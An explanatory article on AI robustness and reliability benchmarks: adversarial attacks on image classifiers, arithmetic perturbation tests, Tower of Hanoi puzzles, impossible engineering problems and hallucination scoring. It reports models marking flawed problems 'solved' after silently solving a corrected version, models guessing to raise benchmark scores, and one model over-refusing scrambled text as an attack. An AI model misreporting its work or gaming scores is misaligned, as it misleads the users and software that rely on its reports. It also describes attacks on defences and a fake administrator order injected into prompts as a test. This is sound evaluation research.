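Instead of searching for attacks, some researchers prove that no allowed change can alter the label. One way is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that the network could produce for any x′ within ε of the picture. If the right label's lowest score in these ranges is above every other label's highest score, no attack within ε can succeed on that picture. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method can fail to certify a picture that is safe.

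RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes a small certified network published in 2020. Its designers proved that it gets at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right under any allowed change, and the best known attack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures. Searching for attacks could not have established the lower one. However, the network gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right.

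A certificate applies only to particular pictures, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so each new picture that a user supplies needs its own proof. Even with a proof, a user who doesn't know the right label learns only that the classifier's label is stable, not whether it is correct. The proof also doesn't cover changes outside the threat model, such as rotating the picture. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that researchers designed to break certified defences. A correct proof can't fail within the distance it covers, so such an attack has to work outside that distance or exploit a mistake.

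For large networks, a common method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most frequent answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method needs a lot of computing, and that the size of change to a picture it can certify against is typically smaller than a change people would fail to notice.

### The record on CIFAR-10

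RobustBench tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. A classifier called MeanSparse would have ranked first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

| | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
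|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Certified network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Record holder, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the record-holding classifier, using 300 million artificial training pictures. To compare it with people, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled it. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average score was 90.46%. This figure is rough because it comes from three insiders, and the comparison favours people because the attack was designed to fool the classifier.

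The labelling also exposed a fault in the test. In 727 of the pictures, too few of the labellers (the three people and GPT-4, a language model) could recognise the original object. The attack had often turned the picture into a convincing image of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. A change of eight steps is therefore sometimes large enough to notice, and no classifier should be expected to reach 100%. Without those pictures, the classifier scores 79.5% and people score about 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points whether or not those pictures are included.

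For several years the gap was closing. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 44.0% for defences published in 2018, 59.5% for 2019, 65.9% for 2020, 71.1% for 2023 and 73.7% for 2024. Then progress stopped, at least on RobustBench. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier first. In July 2026, Bunzel found in *VanillaBench* that the newest classifier on the leaderboard dated from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

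Defended classifiers are also still less accurate than undefended ones on untouched pictures. Bunzel compared them with the best undefended classifiers, which RobustBench doesn't do. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average 93.65% on untouched pictures and the best undefended classifier scores 99.50%, so the defended ones make nearly thirteen times as many mistakes. Some of this gap comes from the design of the networks rather than the defence. The 98 defended classifiers in the comparison average 12.0 percentage points below the best undefended classifier, but 7.6 points below undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design.

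More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching the human score with existing methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness improved only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain required multiplying the data again. That study used cruder attacks, such as changing colours or covering parts of the picture, so it is indirect evidence about robustness to tiny changes.

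There may be no new records partly because few researchers are trying to set them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, describes progress as slow even on this "toy" problem, and argues that the attacks on language models that researchers now study are harder to define, prevent and evaluate. Someone may also have built a better classifier without submitting it to the leaderboard. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, reviews the available defences and finds none that has provable guarantees, is robust in practice and works at large scale.

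### Whether such small changes matter

Many people who use image classifiers have never worried about adversarial images. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but thought that the subject "looks futuristic". The paper attributes this, with some justification, to the usual threat model. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past a filter has no reason to limit the change to eight brightness steps per pixel, and rarely has full access to the classifier. Defences also reduce ordinary accuracy, so a company may reasonably go without them if attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm.

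Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well. They defend it as a necessary but not sufficient test, because a classifier that can't withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The argument is persuasive when attackers can make larger changes, but less so when they can't see inside the classifier.

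They also argue that a clean record on random tests can't rule out rare failures, as the zero-failure bound shows, but a deliberate search might find one quickly. A thorough search that finds nothing is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean record.

Finding a misclassified picture by searching shows that it exists, but not that anyone will come across it by chance. The record holder has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but it gets only about 6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, the 6% figure is the one that matters. For a filter that people are trying to get past, the failure is solved only when people search for it and don't find it, and no image classifier has met that standard.

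## Mathematical word problems

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to provoke them. School arithmetic is useful for studying such mistakes because the answers are easy to check. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The set has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

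By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting their results because they considered the benchmark saturated. But researchers didn't know whether models had seen the test questions in training, or whether they were matching familiar wording without reasoning about the problem. They also didn't know whether the remaining wrong answers were the models' mistakes or errors in the test itself.

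### A freshly written copy

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tests for contamination by comparing scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a new test of the same kind. Annotators at Scale AI, the data company where the researchers worked, wrote the new problems without help from any language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved them without seeing the answer. After a final audit, the researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

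The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. The researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another trial, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.

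The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both tests. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores by a few points, but it accounted for only a small part of them.

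One possible reason the leading models' scores did not drop is that their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could do the mathematics. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no sign of a drop, and the company was unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

A similar check on models from late 2026 is less conclusive. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares scores on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier with scores on puzzles posted after each model's training data ended. All nine models did worse on the newer puzzles, by 6 points (Claude Opus 5.5) to 24 points (Grok 4.7). However, there were only 56 newer puzzles, and only the three largest drops are clearly more than chance. The newer puzzles may also be harder, a possibility that GSM1k's creators had worked to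 rule out.

### Changing the names, the numbers and the kiwis

Researchers can also make new questions by altering old ones. A perturbation test changes details that should not matter and checks whether the model still answers correctly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

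In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The GSM-NoOp version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

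The researchers, who worked at Apple, tested 25 models. The table shows five of them.

| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The drops in accuracy from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for this. They are small, especially in the best models, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that many of them could be due to chance. The 5,000 altered questions are 50 versions of each of 100 problems, so they are not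 independent trials. When the analysis accounted for this, only 8 of 20 open-weight models (models whose developers have published the trained network) showed a statistically significant change.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. A model that makes mistakes multiplying larger numbers is bad at arithmetic, which is a real fault but not the one in question. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant under assumptions that other researchers had proposed.

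Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and Phi-3-mini's by 67, drops far too large to be explained by chance or by larger numbers in the questions. Showing the models eight worked solutions to versions of the same question without the clause mostly didn't help.

Some of the added clauses are arguably ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. People usually assume that a condition is mentioned for a reason, so some readers would leave them out too. Another of o1-preview's answers is harder to defend. A question about the price of school supplies gives today's prices and mentions that they were 10% lower last year. The model subtracted 10% from today's prices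 and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

These mistakes show that the models of 2024 often failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. But o1-preview answered 77% of the GSM-NoOp questions correctly, and this evidence is far too weak to show that models cannot reason.

### Errors in the answer key

When the best models reached about 95% on GSM8K, many people assumed that the remaining errors came from faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this for 15 older benchmarks. They gave 300 GSM8K questions to several models and read every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected one answer. These counts come to 9% of the sample, although their introduction gives 5% as the share of GSM8K that is faulty. The method misses a faulty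 question if every model's answer matches the answer key, so there may be more.

In one removed question, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The solver must find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if the new cows are divided among twenty. A careful solver would point out the contradiction, and the original benchmark would mark that as wrong.

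Vendrow and colleagues called the cleaned tests "platinum benchmarks", on which a reliable model should score 100%. On GSM8K, cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors came from faulty questions. None of the 24 models, which were current in January 2025, got all 274 remaining questions right. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one mistake each, o1 made two, and Mistral Small made 19.

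Some of the real errors followed a pattern that researchers would have missed if they had dismissed the last few errors as noise. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, but then rounded up to 738, with the explanation that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar questions whose answer was a prime number.

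The share of errors caused by flaws in the test itself varies widely between benchmarks. It was 77% for SVAMP, another arithmetic set, but 10% for the Winograd questions. A developer therefore needs to read a model's last few errors before blaming them on the benchmark.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

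The models solved the small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit. Even giving them the correct method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a sign of a fundamental limit.

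Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the failures came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest mistake was in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a three-person boat, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and marked every answer as a failure.

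Lawsen was right about this, and those results should be thrown out, but other results still show that the models failed. According to the rule in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for two can carry up to three pairs across. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed on the three-pair version of this puzzle, which has an 11-move solution.

Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of space. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, and the models could produce at most 64,000 tokens. That is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13. But Claude was already failing at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that most models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. At least one model did write that it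 would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early explains an unfinished list, but not a wrong move. With 12 disks, Claude made a wrong move before its fiftieth move, although it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. The models clearly knew the method, but stating a method is a different ability from carrying it out 255 times in a row without an error. Someone who can run the program has a solution to the puzzle, so which ability matters depends on the use, as with the railway chatbot that was connected to the live timetable.

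The sudden collapse may also be the result of small errors adding up over many moves. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will then complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about three times in 100,000, even though it is no worse at any single move. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but it makes a collapse in complete solutions poor evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. The study still supports the more modest finding that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long series of simple steps in writing.

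### Hard theorems and easy sums

By late 2026 AI models had proved famous theorems that had been open for decades. Mirzadeh and colleagues had defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, stressing novelty to rule out memorised solutions. Proving an open theorem fits this definition very closely, because no solution existed for the model to memorise. Their hypothesis was about the models of 2024, and it is not tenable for the best current ones.

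A model that can prove a theorem may still get easy problems wrong. A research team trying to prove a theorem needs only one success. It can let the model try many times and have mathematicians or proof-checking software reject the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will produce at least one proof more than 99% of the time. A model that gets 99% of school problems right will still make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers, and in everyday use there is often nobody checking for them.

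Whether models still fail on easy problems is therefore a separate question, and retests have had mixed results. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and odd layouts well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences well, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

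All four models that Golsefid tested did badly in two situations. When the prompt included instructions that conflicted with the problem, such as a fake order from an administrator, their accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level. When a question rested on an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer anyway. None of the four was among the best models when the study came out in August 2026, so newer ones may do better. Researchers are also still studying irrelevant clauses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) investigates which parts of a model are responsible when such a clause causes an error.

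*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses harder problems, from the AIME competition, and changes their form in 13 ways, some of which scramble the text. Some open-weight models' accuracy fell to zero on certain changes. The leading companies' closed models mostly stayed accurate, except for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy dropped by 52% on average. The paper attributes this drop to safety training that leads the model to mistake scrambled text for an attack. If so, the model may still be able to solve the problems, but a user with a garbled document wouldn't get an answer.

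Some routine evaluations now also include perturbation tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranks models that choose from a fixed list of options, and 15% of the ranking depends on whether reordering the options, rewording them or negating the question changes a model's choice. If it does, the model gets no credit for that question, a rule similar to the paired scoring of Winograd schemas.

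### Impossible problems marked as solved

A good solver should refuse to solve some problems, such as those with Golsefid's impossible premises. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is valid and the other has a single changed value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer. The models had to mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that anything might be wrong.

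In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. Under the load, the left end should lift by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra flagged the contradiction and marked the problem "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 flagged it too, but ignored the gauge, calculated the answer for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved". The small model Haiku 4.5 accepted the gauge reading and based its answer on it.

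Fable 5.1 and two other recent Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In all 12 replies the model mentioned the flaw, and in 11 it solved a corrected problem but reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would notice the substitution, but software that read only the status would not. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the text of the reply, outside the structured answer. Eight of the 12 misses involved the beam and its gauge, where it is fairly natural to ignore a faulty instrument, so the miss rate may be different for other kinds of problem.

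Three models, including GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 30 flawed problems. By the zero-failure bound, they could still miss nearly one in ten such problems. That bound is too low here because the 30 problems come from only five families.

Across all 14 models, those that solved more valid problems tended to reject more flawed ones, but the relationship was imperfect. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

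The first results also suggested that Anthropic had made great progress between versions, since Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. Yang and Wang began a second round of tests about a day after the first.

| | Flawed problems rejected, first round | Second round, same prompt | Second round, "flawed" offered as a status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23, 26 and 29 of 30 (three runs) | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
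| Opus 4.8 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29 and 28 of 30 (three runs) | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The gap between the two Opus versions had almost vanished, although the prompts and the model name were unchanged. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or Opus 5 simply varied more than three runs had shown. The number of valid problems that Opus 5 solved only fell from 29 to 28, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the difference. The gap between the two Sonnet versions remained, but a usage limit cut short the second round for Sonnet 5.

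The last column shows results for a prompt that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With this change, the models rejected almost every flawed problem, which suggests that many of the earlier misses happened because of how the models reported a flaw or because they didn't look for one. The change also reduced the number of valid problems solved, from 24 to 19 out of 30 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

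## Factual questions answered from memory

A model is more often asked a question whose answer it can't recall than one with no right answer, such as a flawed engineering problem. Asked when a small town's bridge opened, a model can say that it doesn't know or give a plausible year. In tests of this failure, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model could have declined. Models usually take these tests without documents or a search engine, so the tests measure what the models remember from training and whether they can tell when they don't remember.

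### Why guessing pays

*Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues, compares language models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

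Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same things. Model A says so when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and B gets 4 of the other 40 right by luck. B scores 64 and A scores 60, so B ranks higher even though it gave 36 false answers and A gave none. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will keep B.

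This explanation addresses why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training, when developers try to remove them. The paper has a separate statistical argument about why errors arise in the first place. Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests would help much, because a few of them can't outweigh the many benchmarks that penalise "I don't know". They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

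The argument shows which behaviour scores higher, but not how much of the guessing the scoring causes. Developers can train a model to abstain even if this lowers its score by a few points, and some have.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for a wrong answer and to tell the model in advance how many. Let the penalty be k points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

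p − (1 − p)k

points from answering and zero from abstaining. Answering pays when this is positive, which means when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

Kalai and colleagues start with a threshold t, the confidence below which a model should not answer, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). Substituting this for k gives k/(1 + k) = t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Ordinary grading is the case where t = 0 and a wrong answer loses no points.

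| Chance of being right | Expected points, no penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, Model B's score falls from 64 to 28, below Model A's 60. With a penalty of 9, it falls to −260. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 9.

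The right threshold depends on how the answers will be used. Someone playing a pub quiz loses little by guessing, but a nurse checking a dose would rather get no answer than one that has a one in five chance of being wrong. The instructions also have to state the threshold, because a model can't set the right level of caution without information about how much harm a mistake would do.

The scheme works well only for a calibrated model. If a model is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will answer when t = 0.9 and lose 2 points per question on average. This is a reason to use the scheme, since ordinary grading never reveals this overconfidence.

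In OpenAI's own results, the choice of scoring changes which of two models ranks higher. Its SimpleQA benchmark, from 2024, consists of short factual questions, and the grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI compared two of its small models on it when it published the Kalai paper. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Accuracy alone puts the older model slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

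### How AA-Omniscience works

In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released a test that includes such a penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised unclear ones, and people reviewed the results. For example, the agent changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the 2020 Privy Council case.

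The models get no tools or background documents. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong. This instruction is less precise than Kalai and colleagues recommend, because "confident" could mean 51% or 99% sure, so two models could both follow it and behave quite differently.

A judge model, which can also make mistakes, compares each reply with the reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The judge should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did.

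If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which is the penalty for t = 0.5, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero.

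The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 70% means that the model gave a false answer to 70% of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer to the rest. It does not mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

Suppose one model answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70%. That rate applies to the 32% it didn't answer correctly, so it hallucinates on 22.4% of all questions. A more cautious model answers 45% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it hallucinates on 4% of the remaining 55%, or 2.2% of all questions.

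| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 4% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| Wrong, out of answers given (if none are partial) | 24.8% | 4.7% |
| Index, with a penalty of 1 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| The same calculation with a penalty of 9 | −133.6 | 25.2 |

The bold model gives ten times as many false answers as the cautious one, yet scores slightly higher on the index. The order reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.14 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 53%. A researcher who will check every answer may prefer the bold model, since it gives the right answer much more often. The cautious model is far safer for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. The index can't determine which model is better for a particular user, because it applies a fixed penalty for mistakes.

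A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this index would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

A low hallucination rate is therefore not very informative unless accuracy is reported with it. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor source of facts.

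Another gap is that partially correct answers carry no penalty, so a model that can give only a rough coke figure does better by replying "25" than by adding a decimal that may be wrong. This may suit a user who needs only a rough figure, but it is not the same as being able to give the exact one.

### The first year of results

Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Every other model was more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

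That was true of these questions but not of questions in general. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and the firm tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. This selection may also have slightly favored later models. If the firm dropped questions that a 2025 model happened to get right, the remaining set would put that model at a disadvantage compared with a model that wasn't used in the selection.

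Scores rose quickly after that. The table uses the launch results, copies of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from April and September 2026, and the December leaderboard for a revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| | Highest index | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
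| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| December 2026, revised test | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort) |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, but the rise isn't due to easier questions. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

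The model with the lowest hallucination rate has never been the one with the highest index. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. The rate applies to the other 84%, so about 22% of all its replies were false, which is more than were correct.

The next table shows how several models reached their scores. The share of all questions answered wrongly is calculated from the published figures. The autumn results for the original test come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for the two Gemini models on the revised test come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

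| | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | Original | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | Original | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | Revised | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Revised | 58% | 11% | 5% |
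| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | Revised | 79% | About 57% | 12% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, calculated from its accuracy and index, is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's was a year earlier. But Fable 5.2 gives well under half as many false answers, because there are far fewer questions it can't answer. Google's two models are better at abstaining. Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer and gets very few wrong.

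Models now know more and admit more often that they don't know, but the second improvement is uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test in October. OpenAI's best model therefore still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer, more than a year after the company's researchers explained the incentive to guess.

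The rise from 50% to 59% does not show that the newer model gives more false answers, because each percentage covers only the questions that model did not get right. If the older model got 65% of all questions right and the newer one 75% (both figures are invented), false answers would have fallen from 17.5% of all questions to 14.8%.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model learns something. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it declines or partly answers 9. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't get right, which is 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it now declines, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%.

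This oddity affects the firm's overall ranking of models. In the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test counts for 10 points out of 100, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5. With the extra right answer, Fable 5.2 would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for its higher hallucination rate, so its overall score would fall slightly even though it answered more questions correctly. A model that refused every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating. The index has neither problem, since a newly learned answer always raises it and a model that refuses every question scores zero.

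### Why Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%

Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on 30 September 2026 and 4% on 28 October. The two figures come from different versions of the test, so the drop does not by itself show that Argon improved.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the revised version on 27 October. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It then added new questions and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. The judge is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the Gemini model that Jackson and colleagues used. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

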